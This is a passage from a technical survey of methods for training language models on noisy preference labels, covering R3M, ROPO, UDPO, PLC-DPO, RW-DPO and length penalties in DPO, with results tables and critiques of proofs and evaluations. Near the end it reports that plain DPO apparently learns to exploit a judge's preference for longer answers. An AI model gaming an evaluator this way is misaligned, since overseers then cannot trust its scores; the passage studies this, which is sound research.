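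Memorisation could also make R3M fail, since a flipped pair that the language model has memorised has a positive margin and gets no noise term at λ = 0.7. R3M, like robust DPO, is therefore safer with few passes through the data. The flags can be unreliable even without a language model. In later simulations by Luo and colleagues, only 19% of the examples that this kind of penalty flagged were really flipped.

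### Robotic control with three kinds of noise

Bukharin and colleagues first tested R3M on simulated robots, where the true reward is known. The tasks were three walking robots called HalfCheetah, Ant and Hopper. A small neural network learned a reward from comparisons between short stretches of movement, and PPO trained the robot to maximise it. They simulated three kinds of labelling error, each at three levels:

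- Stochastic noise produces the errors on close pairs described earlier. The label follows σ(gap/τ), with τ set to 1, 2 or 3.
- Myopic noise comes from annotators who give too much weight to the most recent moments, so the errors are systematic.
- Irrational noise reverses the labels of the clearest pairs in each batch. At the three levels, it reverses about 6%, 12.5% and 25% of the labels in a batch of 64.

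The score is the robot's return divided by the return of a robot trained on the true reward, averaged over ten seeds. R3M beat the standard loss in 26 of the 27 combinations of task, noise type and level. The results below, with standard deviations, show the range.

| Task and noise | Standard loss | R3M |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper, stochastic, τ = 2 | 0.41 ± 0.23 | 0.65 ± 0.12 |
| Ant, stochastic, τ = 2 | 0.67 ± 0.34 | 0.85 ± 0.07 |
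| HalfCheetah, myopic, strongest level | 0.69 ± 0.07 | 0.79 ± 0.11 |
| HalfCheetah, irrational, 6% | 0.94 ± 0.08 | 0.90 ± 0.07 |
| HalfCheetah, irrational, 25% | 0.09 ± 0.25 | 0.21 ± 0.29 |

The consistent direction of the gaps is better evidence than any single gap, because many of them are small compared with the variation between seeds. Training still failed with R3M when annotators mislabelled the clearest quarter of the pairs.

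Tuning probably explains part of R3M's advantage. Bukharin and colleagues chose the settings by the robots' performance, separately for each task and noise level, and R3M had nine candidate values of λ in addition to the settings it shared with the standard loss. Even if λ made no difference, and runs varied with a standard deviation of 0.2, picking the best of 81 ten-run averages instead of the best of nine would raise the score on Ant and HalfCheetah by about 0.06. That could account for many of the smaller gains, but not for the gains of 0.18 and 0.24 in the table.

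The stochastic results are also hard to attribute to outliers, because stochastic errors can shrink the learned margins but don't reverse the ranking when there is enough data. In 15 of the 27 combinations the best λ was below 0.5, so the cap applied even to some pairs that the reward model ordered as labelled. At such values R3M resembles a general change to the loss more than a method for finding rare labelling errors.

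Wrong labels were nonetheless much more common among the pairs with a positive noise term than among the rest, for all three kinds of noise.

### Llama-2 on dialogue and summaries

For the DPO version, Bukharin and colleagues trained Llama-2 7B on the Anthropic HH dialogues and the Reddit TL;DR summaries, without adding any label flips. Claude 3 Sonnet compared each model's answers to 800 prompts with those of the reference model. It saw each pair in both orders, and an answer had to win both times to count as a win. The researchers also report a score based on wins minus losses, from which the share of losses can be calculated.

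| Method | Dialogue: wins | Dialogue: losses | Summaries: wins | Summaries: losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 59.88% | 11.2% | 57.71% | 9.0% |
| DPO with dropout | 61.88% | 15.0% | 53.88% | 12.3% |
| Data filtering | 55.13% | 20.2% | 62.63% | 10.5% |
| R3M | 64.13% | 11.5% | 62.13% | 11.1% |

R3M's win rate was about four percentage points higher than DPO's on both tasks. Its loss rate was no lower, so the extra wins came from comparisons that had been undecided. On summaries, its loss rate was two points higher, which halves its net gain to 2.3 points.

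The standard error of each difference in win rate is about 2.4 points if we treat the two sets of verdicts as independent. Each gain is therefore about 1.8 standard errors, just below the usual threshold for significance, though a paired comparison might be more precise. The results neither control for length nor account for variation between training runs. R3M could also be tuned over three values of λ on each task, while DPO has no λ to tune.

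Data filtering involves training a DPO model, dropping the pairs whose margins fall below a threshold, and training again from the start. It did slightly better than R3M on summaries but required twice as much training, and it did worse than plain DPO on dialogue.

R3M gave a positive noise term to 1.2% of the dialogue pairs and 10.8% of the summary pairs. Bukharin and colleagues take this as a sign that both datasets contain wrong labels, and that the summary data may contain more. These shares depend on λ and on how large the margins have become, so they are not estimates of the flip rate. The λ values they tried on dialogue, 0.75 to 0.85, put the threshold between −1.1 and −1.7. Many flipped pairs may never reach a margin that low, especially at a small β.

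The low share on dialogue also makes the gain there puzzling. With λ at 0.75 or above, the cap lowers a flagged pair's weight by at most 0.25. If it affects 1.2% of the pairs, the average weight falls by no more than 0.003, from a starting value of 0.5. Such a small change seems unlikely to raise the win rate by four points, and chance or tuning is a simpler explanation. The average weight on summaries could fall by up to 0.04, so a real effect is more plausible there.

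To check the flags, Bukharin and colleagues asked Claude 3 to judge a subset of the training pairs. It agreed with the human label less often when the noise term was positive. This is consistent with these labels being wrong more often, but judges also disagree more on difficult pairs. Claude 3 also judged the final answers, so a method that gives less weight to labels Claude 3 disagrees with has an advantage in this test, whether or not those labels are wrong.

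They then flipped some of the training labels at random. R3M scored higher than DPO at every flip rate they tried, and on summaries its lead was larger with added flips than without. On the original data, R3M also beat DPO when λ was close to its best value.

### What the theorem covers

Bukharin and colleagues also present a proof that R3M learns the true reward and identifies the outliers, provided that the number of wrong labels grows more slowly than the number of pairs. Their Theorem 4.4 considers a finite table of prompts and answers, with n pairs of which at most s have a true noise term other than zero. It limits the average squared error in the reward gaps, plus the average squared error in the noise terms, to

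(4/γ²) · (4s + C₀ · K) / n,

where K is the number of prompts times the number of answers, C₀ is a constant, and γ is at most ¼.

The theorem sets λ = 1/n in a loss that averages over the pairs but adds up the noise terms:

(1/n) · Σ −log σ(mᵢ + ξᵢ) + λ · Σ |ξᵢ|.

Multiplying the objective by n doesn't change which solution is best, and turns it into a sum over pairs of −log σ(mᵢ + ξᵢ) + nλ · |ξᵢ|. The penalty weight for each pair is therefore nλ, which is 1 when λ = 1/n. The closed form shows that every noise term is zero at that weight, so the theorem is about ordinary training without noise terms. It does not cover the experiments, which used weights of 0.1 to 0.9.

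A slightly smaller λ would not repair the proof, which needs the penalty to be at least as large as the steepest slope of the loss in any noise term, evaluated at the true noise. If no fitted reward gap exceeds D and no true noise term exceeds C, the penalty per pair must be at least σ(D + C) to guarantee this. But a noise term can become positive only if the penalty per pair is below σ(D), which is smaller than σ(D + C).

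If the rest of the proof is sound, the theorem is still mildly reassuring about ordinary training, because it implies that the harm from wrong labels goes to zero as their share does. It doesn't show that noise terms improve on plain DPO or that R3M flags the right pairs. Even the bound on the error in the noise terms doesn't require detecting any outliers, because setting every term to zero gives an average squared error of at most s · C²/n, which is small whenever outliers are rare.

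Luo and colleagues point out that in real datasets the share of wrong labels doesn't shrink as more data arrive. With 20% of the labels wrong, the bound is at least 64 × 4 × 0.2, or about 51, which is too large to be informative when typical reward gaps are only a few units. A different approach does have guarantees for a fixed share of errors. In *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2026) assume linear rewards and a known limit on the share of corrupted pairs. They fit the reward after leaving out that share of the data, removing the pairs whose labels are least probable under the model, so suspect pairs have no influence rather than a capped one.

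## Weighting, discarding or reversing suspect pairs

When a model's prediction contradicts a pair's label, a training method can reduce the pair's weight, drop the pair or train on the reversed label. Each option helps only if the label is wrong, and a single label gives little evidence of whether it is.

### How much one label reveals

Luo and colleagues derive the limit for a perfect model, one that knows the true margin d between two answers. They assume that flipped and unflipped labels are equally common. The best rule is then to call a label flipped whenever it favours the worse answer. But annotators who follow the Bradley-Terry model sometimes choose the worse answer too, so even this rule misclassifies a pair with probability

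1 / (1 + e^|d|).

This is 50% for a tie, 27% at a margin of 1 and 5% at a margin of 3.

Flipped labels are usually a minority, so a label that contradicts the model's preference is less suspicious than it looks. The odds that it is flipped are e^|d| · ε/(1 − ε), where d is the model's reward margin between the two responses and ε is the flip rate. With a flip rate of 20%, the probability of a flip is 40% at a margin of 1 and 83% at a margin of 3. Below a margin of 1.39, the label is more likely to be a genuine preference between two close responses than a flip.

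A method needs margins of about log n to find every flipped label among n pairs. For 20,000 pairs that is 9.9, which corresponds to a preference of 99.995%, and few real comparisons are that clear. Real methods also have to estimate the margin with a model trained on the same labels, so they will do worse than this limit.

### Letting the influence of suspect pairs fade

Liang and colleagues proposed ROPO (robust preference optimisation), which reduces the weight of strongly contradicted pairs and then discards some of them. Its gradient weight is

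4b/(1 + b)² · σ(−m) · (1 + b · σ(m)),

where b is 14 by default. This comes from adding a second term, σ(−m), to the DPO loss and weighting it b times as heavily. Minimising σ(−m) is the same as maximising the average probability of the recorded labels, as Dr. DPO does at its default setting. Random flips below 50% don't move the minimum of this term, but the minimum turns every majority into certainty. Liang and colleagues keep some of the DPO loss partly because it learns softer preferences.

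Partway through training, ROPO drops the 20% of pairs with the highest loss. The model then writes new answers to the prompts from those pairs, so the prompts stay in use. ROPO pairs each new answer, as the rejected one, with an original answer, and adds the pair with the lowest loss to the data. In a test on Reddit summaries with some labels deliberately flipped, flipped pairs made up 60% of the fifth with the highest ROPO loss, compared with 34% of the fifth with the highest DPO loss.

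ROPO's win rate with Llama-2-7B on those summaries was 78.8% without added flips and 79.2% with 40% of labels flipped, while DPO's fell from 56.8% to 35.2%. Liang and colleagues attribute the 22-point lead without added flips to errors already in the data. The extra pairs could also explain that lead, as could longer answers, since the win rates are not controlled for length.

The ROPO paper also tests the method's parts separately, using Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback. With 40% of labels flipped, DPO scored 82.7%, the new loss alone 86.3%, the loss with filtering 88.1%, and the full method 87.7%. The paper calls filtering the most effective part, but the loss accounts for about two-thirds of the improvement over DPO that the two achieve together.

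In 2025, Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne proposed Hölder-DPO, which uses what Luo and colleagues call a redescending loss. As the model favours the rejected response more strongly, the pair's influence on training first rises and then falls back towards zero. The penalty for regression outliers proposed by She and Owen works the same way.

UDPO, from Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, also has a gradient that vanishes for strongly contradicted pairs. Its loss is

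−log( σ(m) + a · σ(−m) ), with a = ε/(1 − ε).

Up to a constant, this is the exact loss for a known flip rate, the one that conservative DPO approximates. The gradient weights of the three losses compare as follows:

| Margin m | Plain DPO | ROPO, b = 14 | UDPO, ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | 1.00 | 0.26 | 0.01 |
| −3 | 0.95 | 0.39 | 0.12 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.04 |

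Wang and colleagues prove that UDPO still finds the right optimum if the developer sets ε too high, but they assume that everyone would agree on the better answer if there were no noise. That assumption fails in the earlier example of a 90% preference with 20% of labels flipped, where setting ε to 0.3 makes the margin grow without limit under UDPO, as it does under robust DPO.

### Estimating the chance that a label is wrong

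The exact loss also works with a different flip rate for each pair. FA-DPO (flipping-aware DPO), the method in *When Human Preferences Flip*, predicts this rate with a logistic regression on six features of the pair: the two answers' average length, average log-probability and average implicit reward, and the gap between the answers on each of these measures. Training alternates between the regression and the language model. If the predicted flip rate is above 50%, the gradient changes sign and the model learns the reversed label.

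FA-DPO can learn that labels are less reliable when the two answers differ greatly in length. But all six of its features stay the same if the answers swap places, so it can't learn that annotators make more mistakes when the better answer is shorter, which is the error that teaches a model to write longer answers.

In the test with feature-dependent flips mentioned earlier, FA-DPO could use only the length features. With 40% of UltraFeedback labels flipped, Llama-3.1-8B trained with FA-DPO reached 78.9% accuracy on clean pairs and a 68.5% win rate, compared with 65.0% and 56.1% under DPO. These flips suit FA-DPO because they follow a pattern it can learn. On the original labels, with a smaller model, FA-DPO was more accurate than DPO (73.1% against 68.2%), but the win rates were almost equal.

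Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, estimate a reliability R for each annotator instead. The reliability weight of a label is the probability that it is correct, given the current margin:

w = R · σ(m) / ( R · σ(m) + (1 − R) · σ(−m) ).

The model then trains on w · L(m) + (1 − w) · L(−m), where L(m) is again the DPO loss −log σ(m). After each batch, R moves towards the average w of that annotator's labels.

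RE-PO's gradient weight is w − σ(m), which is positive whenever R is above one half, so the pair still pushes the model towards the recorded label. At R = 0.8 and m = −3, for example, w is 0.17 and the gradient weight is 0.12, so the push is weak. UDPO gives the same weight at a flip rate of 20%, because both methods use the same probability model. Cao and colleagues write that the loss "flips the optimization direction toward the true preference" when w approaches zero, but this does not happen when R is above one half. RE-PO adds an estimate of the flip rate for each annotator. If all the labels come from one source, it estimates a single rate for the whole dataset.

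Cao and colleagues prove that RE-PO recovers the true reliabilities if the model's preferences already match the true ones. If the model has memorised its training labels, every w is close to 1 and the estimated reliabilities also rise towards 1. In their experiments, RE-PO raised win rates on AlpacaEval 2 by up to 7.0 points across four training losses and two base models.

### PLC-DPO mixes three losses

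PLC-DPO (posterior label correction) treats each pair as a mixture of three states: clean, flipped and tied. Cho and colleagues update the model as follows:

1. Standardise the margin, z = (m − μ)/s, where μ and s are running estimates of the mean and standard deviation of recent margins.
2. Give each state a score: log p_clean + z/τ₁ for clean, log p_flip − z/τ₁ for flipped, and log p_tie − |z|/τ₂ for tied. The three p values are fixed starting weights, and τ₁ and τ₂ control how much the margin counts.
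3. Exponentiate the scores and divide them by their sum, which gives weights q_clean, q_flip and q_tie.
4. Mix three losses: L_mix = q_clean · L(m) + q_flip · L(−m) + q_tie · L(−|m|). The loss for ties grows with the margin in either direction, so it pulls the margin towards zero.
5. Calculate a confidence C = ( (largest q − 1/3) / (2/3) )^κ, which is 0 if the three weights are equal and 1 if one state has all the weight.
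6. Minimise (1 − γC) · L(m) + γC · L_mix.

The gradient treats the state weights as constants, so the model can't lower its loss by reclassifying pairs. During a warm-up, γ is zero and training is plain DPO. The main experiments use a warm-up of 7% of the steps, a maximum γ of 0.85, τ₁ = 0.55, τ₂ = 1.15 and κ = 0.8. With these settings and illustrative starting weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the state weights are:

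| Standardised margin z | Clean | Flipped | Tied | Share of the loss on the reversed label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.83 |
| −1 | 0.16 | 0.78 | 0.05 | 0.48 |
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

Standardising is useful because margins grow during training, so a fixed threshold would flag a different share of pairs at each stage. But subtracting the mean makes PLC-DPO correct pairs with below-average margins, even if those margins don't contradict the recorded label. For example, if margins average 1 with a standard deviation of 1, a pair at m = 0 has z = −1. About half of its loss is then on the reversed label, so the gradients from the two labels roughly cancel.

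Cho and colleagues removed components in turn, using a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The full method won 59.0% of comparisons against DPO, averaged over four benchmarks. It won 51.6% without the flipped state and 48.9% without both the warm-up and the confidence factor. Removing either the tied state or the standardisation lowered the win rate by only about 1.4 points. In a separate test with a 7-billion-parameter model, the method scored 57.9% without a warm-up and 58.3% with the default setting. The confidence factor may therefore matter more than the warm-up.

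The tied state gets only slightly more weight on real ties. On a dataset with several human labels per pair, its average weight was 0.081 when the annotators agreed unanimously and 0.100 when most of them called a tie. When Cho and colleagues replaced 30% of the training pairs with pairs of equally rated answers, PLC-DPO won 68.5% of comparisons with DPO trained on the same data, up from 58.3% without added ties.

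### RW-DPO estimates a weight for each pair

RW-DPO (reliability-weighted DPO) gives each pair a reliability weight w between 0 and 1, and models the probability of the recorded label as

w · σ(m) + (1 − w) · σ(−m).

At w = 1 this is plain DPO, at w = 0.5 the pair teaches the model nothing, and at w = 0 the label is fully reversed. The gradient weight is

(2w − 1) · σ(m) · σ(−m) / ( w · σ(m) + (1 − w) · σ(−m) ).

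If lowering w were free, every contradicted label would end up reversed. Luo and colleagues therefore charge a penalty, as R3M does for its noise terms. Their penalty stops growing once w is small, so a full reversal has a finite price. Two settings control it, a cut c and a saturation weight w_sat. After some initial training with plain DPO, all weights start at 1, and each update goes as follows:

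1. Estimate the spread of the margins as s = 1.4826 times the median distance of the margins from their median. Extreme pairs barely affect this estimate.
2. Compute z = m/s and g = tanh(z/2). Nothing is subtracted from m, so z is negative only if the model contradicts the label.
3. Work out the current price of lowering the weight, k = (e^c − 1) · max( 1 − log w / log w_sat, 0 ).
4. If g is zero or positive, set w to 1. If g is negative and k is zero, set w to 0. Otherwise set w to the smaller of 1 and k · (1 + |g|) / ( 2 · |g| · (1 + k) ).
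5. Train the model with these weights and the original margins, then repeat.

On the first pass, a pair loses weight only if z is below −c. The penalty falls along with the weight, so the weight can keep falling on later passes. For example, with c = 1 and w_sat = 0.3, if a pair at z = −2 keeps the same margin, its weight goes from 1 to 0.73, 0.65 and 0.61, and eventually to 0. With the language-model experiment's settings, c = 0.85 and w_sat = 0.005, the same pair's weight stops at 0.64. No pair's weight can fall below 0.54 at those settings, so RW-DPO never reversed a label in that experiment.

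A weight of 0.64 sounds mild, but it leaves a contradicted pair with at most 28% of its gradient under plain DPO.

Luo and colleagues prove that RW-DPO can recover the true preferences and identify the clear flips even when a fixed share of labels is wrong. The theory for R3M could not establish this. The proof assumes a linear model, very large margins and training that starts from roughly the right direction. If systematic errors have already pulled DPO towards the wrong preference, RW-DPO stays near that preference. The main theorems also require a smaller cut than any used in the experiments. A further result covers the settings that allow reversal, but not those used for the language model.

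### How accurate the flags are

In simulations, Luo and colleagues flipped 5% or 10% of the labels, choosing only pairs with a true margin of at least 3.5. They tuned every method on a separate set of clean labels.

| Method | Flips flagged | Correct labels flagged | Flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discarding the worst-fitting pairs | 94% | 0.4% | 95% |
| RW-DPO | 95% | 0.8% | 91% |
| PLC-DPO | 99% | 15% | 35% |
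| Absolute-value noise penalty | 99% | 35% | 19% |

RW-DPO flags flipped pairs far more accurately than PLC-DPO or R3M's absolute-value penalty. But discarding the worst-fitting pairs works just as well here, and the two methods had nearly equal errors in the learned direction. When pairs with margins as low as 1.5 could be flipped, RW-DPO found 70% of the flipped pairs, and 83% of its flags were correct.

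When labels were flipped at random, RW-DPO had the lowest relative error, which combines errors in the direction and strength of the learned preference. Its relative error was 0.381, compared with 0.385 for the exact loss with one flip rate and 0.632 for DPO. Nearly all of the improvement over DPO was in strength. Direction determines how a model ranks answers, and the error in direction was 0.378 for RW-DPO and 0.383 for DPO.

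Flags are much less reliable on a language model. After training Qwen2.5-1.5B on UltraFeedback with 10% to 30% of the labels flipped, RW-DPO flagged about 30% of the flipped pairs and 11–13% of the others. Only 24% of the flags were right at a flip rate of 10%, and half were right at 30%. These flags are too inaccurate to justify reversing labels, but they could help decide which pairs to label again, since a flagged pair is more than twice as likely to be wrong as a random one at a flip rate of 10%.

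### The language-model comparison

For the injected-flip test described earlier, Luo and colleagues used Cho and colleagues' training recipe and evaluation code. The two methods that received the true flip rate were robust DPO and conservative DPO. The win rates (%) against DPO trained on the original labels, with standard deviations between seeds, were:

| Method | No added flips | 10% | 20% | 30% |
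|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0 ± 1.1 | 45.9 ± 1.0 | 41.7 ± 1.8 | 34.5 ± 0.2 |
| Robust DPO | – | 49.4 ± 0.6 | 46.6 ± 0.8 | 40.0 ± 1.3 |
| Conservative DPO | – | 43.9 ± 0.9 | 36.6 ± 0.8 | 29.9 ± 0.6 |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8 ± 0.5 | 53.7 ± 0.6 | 54.2 ± 1.7 | 54.0 ± 1.8 |
| RW-DPO | 52.8 ± 0.2 | 53.4 ± 1.2 | 53.7 ± 1.1 | 55.1 ± 2.9 |

PLC-DPO and RW-DPO perform no worse as the flip rate rises, and their leads over the other methods are large compared with the variation between seeds. At a 30% flip rate, the gap between the two is too small to show which is better. Luo and colleagues used a reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, as the judge and did not report answer lengths or KL divergence.

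Cho and colleagues had earlier compared PLC-DPO with other methods on 57 combinations of dataset, base model and benchmark, with the same judge. They used one fixed recipe and mostly a single run for each model. The average win rates (%) against DPO trained on the same data were:

| Training data | PLC-DPO | "rDPO" | Dr. DPO | RE-PO | ROPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 60.7 | 45.4 | 50.2 | 48.0 | 59.6 |
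| HH-Golden | 74.3 | 78.9 | 52.7 | 50.4 | 39.0 |
| Nectar-60k | 50.6 | 49.2 | 48.5 | 49.9 | 34.6 |
| ORPO-mix-40k | 50.2 | 48.1 | 49.2 | 48.8 | 48.9 |
| All 57 combinations | 60.5 | 55.5 | 50.3 | 49.2 | 46.7 |

PLC-DPO's average lead comes from two of the four datasets. On the other two, Nectar and ORPO-mix, it only matches DPO, perhaps because their labels are cleaner. When Cho and colleagues flipped 30% of those labels, PLC-DPO's win rate rose to 72.3% on Nectar and 69.5% on ORPO-mix.

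ROPO's results show the risk of discarding a fixed share of the data. On a smaller set of three benchmarks, it won 25.9% of comparisons after training on the original Nectar labels, but 69.3% after 30% of those labels were flipped.

"rDPO" could mean either robust DPO or the length-penalised DPO in Park and colleagues' paper on length, which Cho and colleagues cite for the method. If they ran the length-penalised version, the table has no results for robust DPO, and the runner-up corrects for length rather than noise.

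To check the reward model's judgements, Cho and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge some of the answers from a 7-billion-parameter model. On the 80 prompts of the Vicuna benchmark, PLC-DPO's win rate was 76.9% with the reward model and 61.3% with Claude. On 200 AlpacaEval 2 prompts judged by Claude, the win rates were 56.8% for PLC-DPO and 56.5% for ROPO. The standard errors are about 3.5 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 5.5 on Vicuna, so these results support a gain over DPO but not a lead over ROPO.

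### Finding errors or amplifying the majority

If PLC-DPO and RW-DPO improve the model by finding wrong labels, their corrections should fall mostly on flipped pairs. Luo and colleagues tested this in the language-model experiment. They measured RW-DPO's correction of a pair as 1 − w and PLC-DPO's as the weight on the reversed label.

| Flip rate | PLC-DPO's correction on flipped pairs | RW-DPO's correction on flipped pairs |
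|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 26% |
| 20% | 20% | 43% |
| 30% | 30% | 51% |

The pairs PLC-DPO corrected were no more likely to be flipped than pairs chosen at random, yet its win rates were as high as RW-DPO's. This suggests that the gain did not come from finding the errors.

However, the measurement puts PLC-DPO at a disadvantage. Luo and colleagues took RW-DPO's weights from the second pass through the data, but recalculated PLC-DPO's from the finished model, which had trained on every pair twice and may have memorised some flipped labels. Cho and colleagues found better targeting when they tracked the weights during training. With 20% of labels flipped, PLC-DPO gave the flipped state an average weight of 0.47 on flipped pairs and 0.20 on the rest. A randomly chosen flipped pair had a higher weight than a randomly chosen unflipped pair 73% of the time (chance is 50%). But when they placed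 the flips on hard pairs, that figure was only 29% at a flip rate of 5%, 49% at 20% and 59% at 30%. At low flip rates, PLC-DPO was therefore more likely to correct an unflipped pair than a flipped one.

The accuracy results are also evidence against the idea that these methods detect wrong labels. A method that had repaired the labels should have learned the original preferences better, but PLC-DPO and RW-DPO, which had the highest win rates, had the lowest accuracy. With 30% of labels flipped, they ordered 61.0% and 61.2% of clean test pairs correctly, compared with 65.3% for DPO and 66.9% for conservative DPO.

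The choice of judge may partly explain these results. Cho and colleagues count it in PLC-DPO's favour that its flipped state predicts which UltraFeedback labels an independent reward model disagrees with. But that reward model, which disagrees with 22.9% of the labels, is also the judge. PLC-DPO therefore tends to reverse labels the judge disagrees with, which raises its score whether or not those labels are wrong. RW-DPO may have the same advantage.

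Both methods also weaken the labels that oppose what the model has already learned, so the model learns the majority preference faster. That would help even without added flips, where both methods beat DPO. It would help most if the models were still undertrained, and they probably were. DPO on the original labels won only 37.8% of comparisons after one pass against the same method after two. At a flip rate of 30%, PLC-DPO's lead over DPO grew from 6 points after one pass to 20 after two. The results for the other methods also fit this explanation, since robust DPO increases every pair's gradient weight and beat DPO, while conservative DPO reduces every weight and did worse.

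Researchers could help test whether RW-DPO's gain comes from finding errors by assigning the weights from an RW-DPO run to randomly chosen pairs and training again. If the win rate stayed near 54%, finding errors could not explain the gain. If it fell, they would still need to compare answer lengths and KL divergence, because a stronger majority preference can also make answers longer and move the model further from the reference.

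## Removing length from the training signal

DPO can make a model write too much even after a developer corrects every wrong label. One reason is that the labels may favour longer answers. The other is that the implicit reward is a sum over tokens, so a small change per token adds up to a large one in a long answer. A length penalty directly offsets a preference for length, while other methods change how the reward is summed over tokens.

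### Where the extra length comes from

A weak preference in the labels can have a large effect, because the best model divides every reward by β. Suppose each extra token adds b to the log-odds that annotators choose an answer, as in the regression used for the audit. DPO then learns a reward of b per token, and each extra token multiplies an answer's probability by e^(b/β). If lengths are roughly normal with the same spread for every group of answers, and the two lengths in a pair are independent, the average answer grows by

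(average length gap between chosen and rejected answers) / β.

At β = 0.1, the 3.9-token gap in Anthropic HH would add 39 tokens to answers that average 78, and the 2.7-token gap in TL;DR would add 27 to summaries that average 37. Halving β would double both increases. These figures are rough because real lengths are not normally distributed and better answers may need more words, but they fit the earlier finding that the smallest β gives the longest answers.

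Park and colleagues found signs of a second cause of length bias in the implicit rewards of their trained models. The reward had little or no correlation with length on answers from the training data, but length explained 30–46% of the variance in the reward on answers the models generated. They conclude that the bias arises on text outside the training data, much as a separate reward model gives unreliable scores to unfamiliar text.

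Part of that correlation comes from how the implicit reward is calculated. Averaged over a model's own answers, the log-ratio equals the KL divergence, which is never negative. If the divergence is 0.1 per token and β is 0.1, the average implicit reward is 1.5 for a 150-token answer and 3.0 for a 300-token answer, even if the model has no preference for length. The 30–46% figure therefore shows that reward and length rise together, but not that the reward makes the model write more.

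### Charging for each token

Park and colleagues start from the RLHF objective and subtract a length penalty α for each of the |y| tokens in an answer. The model now has to maximise

average of [ r(x, y) − α · |y| ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The derivation of DPO works as before, with r − α · |y| in place of r. The best model is

q(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · e^((r(x, y) − α · |y|)/β) / Z(x),

and solving for the reward gives

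r(x, y) = β · log( q(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + α · |y| + β · log Z(x).

The penalty has moved to the other side of the equation and changed sign. Annotators judge answers by r, without the penalty, so r is what goes into the Bradley-Terry model. The log Z terms cancel as usual, which leaves the margin

m = β · log( π(chosen | x) / π_ref(chosen | x) ) − β · log( π(rejected | x) / π_ref(rejected | x) ) + α · ( |chosen| − |rejected| ).

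The plus sign gives a longer chosen answer a larger margin, which reduces what the model itself learns from the pair. Training stops increasing a pair's margin once it is large enough to explain the label, and the length term already supplies part of it. If the labels imply a margin of 1.0 and length supplies 0.5, the model's implicit rewards need to differ by only 0.5. If the chosen answer is the shorter one, length contributes −0.5, so they need to differ by 1.5.

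*Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks*, a survey by Winata, Zhao and colleagues (2024), writes the length term with a minus sign. The survey starts from the same penalised objective, which the minus sign contradicts. A developer who copied the formula would reward the model by α for every extra token.

The difference is visible at the first training step, when both implicit rewards are zero. With α = 0.01 and a 50-token difference, the length term is 0.5 in size, and the gradient weights are:

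| Sign of the length term | Chosen answer is longer | Chosen answer is shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Plus (correct) | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| Minus | 0.62 | 0.38 |

This makes the sign easy to test in code. Before any training, a pair with a longer chosen answer should have a loss below 0.69, the loss at a margin of zero.

### How large the penalty should be

In the formula for the best model, each extra token multiplies an answer's probability by e^(−α/β), so the effect of α depends on β. At α = 0.01 and β = 0.1, each token reduces the probability by about 10%, and 50 extra tokens reduce it by a factor of about 150 for the same reward. At β = 0.5, with the same α, 50 extra tokens reduce it by a factor of only 2.7.

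An audit can provide a starting value for α. If the labels contain a preference of b per token after accounting for quality, DPO with the penalty learns a preference of b − α, so α = b removes it exactly. In the earlier example, where an extra 100 tokens adds 0.4 to the log-odds, α should be 0.004. With α = 0.01, the model would learn to favour shorter answers, and would choose the longer of two equally good answers only 35% of the time when they differ by 100 tokens.

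Published penalties are well above this level. Under the same assumptions, b is about 0.0007 in HH and 0.014 in TL;DR, while Park and colleagues used penalties of 0.01 and 0.05. In theory, such penalties should have made the answers much shorter than the starting model's, but the answers were still slightly longer. Either the training runs ended far from the theoretical optimum, or the penalty was also limiting length growth that the labels did not cause.

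### Results with the penalty

Park and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B on both datasets at three values of β. They sampled 256 answers from each model and had GPT-4 compare them with the dataset's chosen answers. At a given β, the penalty made answers much shorter, and the win rate rose slightly on dialogue and fell slightly on summaries. Neither change in win rate was statistically significant, though with 256 comparisons the 90% interval is about five points either way. GPT-4 tends to favour long answers, so a steady win rate with much shorter answers probably means quality improved.

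The penalty looks better when outputs of similar length are compared. On summaries, penalised runs won close to 15% more comparisons than plain DPO runs with a larger β and equally short outputs. This gain is slightly smaller than the one reported earlier for dialogue.

Park and colleagues also followed two dialogue runs, one with plain DPO and one with a length penalty, through two passes of the data at β = 0.1. Plain DPO reached its best win rate within the first tenth of the first pass, after which only its answer length and KL divergence kept growing. The penalised model improved throughout and finished with a higher win rate than plain DPO, at almost half the length and less than 40% of the KL divergence. Park and colleagues suggest that plain DPO first learns to exploit the judge's bias towards longer answers and then fails to learn subtler features. The steady improvement under a length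 penalty may not hold for other tasks, since summary quality still peaked and then declined with a penalty in the 2024 study of overoptimisation.

Anyone reproducing these results has to guess some of the settings. The paper gives α as 0.01 for the main dialogue runs but 0.1 for the two-pass run, and as 0.05 for summaries in one place but 0.2 and 0.5 in another. The larger values may be misprints, since at α = 0.5 a 20-token length difference would add 10 to the margin, and pairs with a longer chosen summary would have almost no weight.

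### Repeated rounds of training

Length becomes a bigger problem when a model trains on its own answers, because each round starts from the longer answers of the last. In *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) apply the penalty in this setting and call the method iLR-DPO. Each round has three steps:

1. The latest model writes two answers to each prompt.
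2. A reward model with 34 billion parameters labels the better one.
3. DPO with the length penalty trains the model on these pairs, with the model from the start of the round as the reference.

They started from OpenChat-3.5, a model with 7 billion parameters. The first round used existing answers and no penalty, and the later rounds used α = 0.02. On AlpacaEval 2, with GPT-4 Preview as the baseline, the results were:

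| Model | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 17.7% | 12.4% | 1,376 |
| Round 1, no penalty | 29.4% | 30.5% | 2,058 |
| Round 2 | 42.1% | 41.7% | 1,938 |
| Round 3 | 50.5% | 50.3% | 2,045 |
| Round 3, no penalty in any round | 45.5% | 57.6% | about 5,600 |

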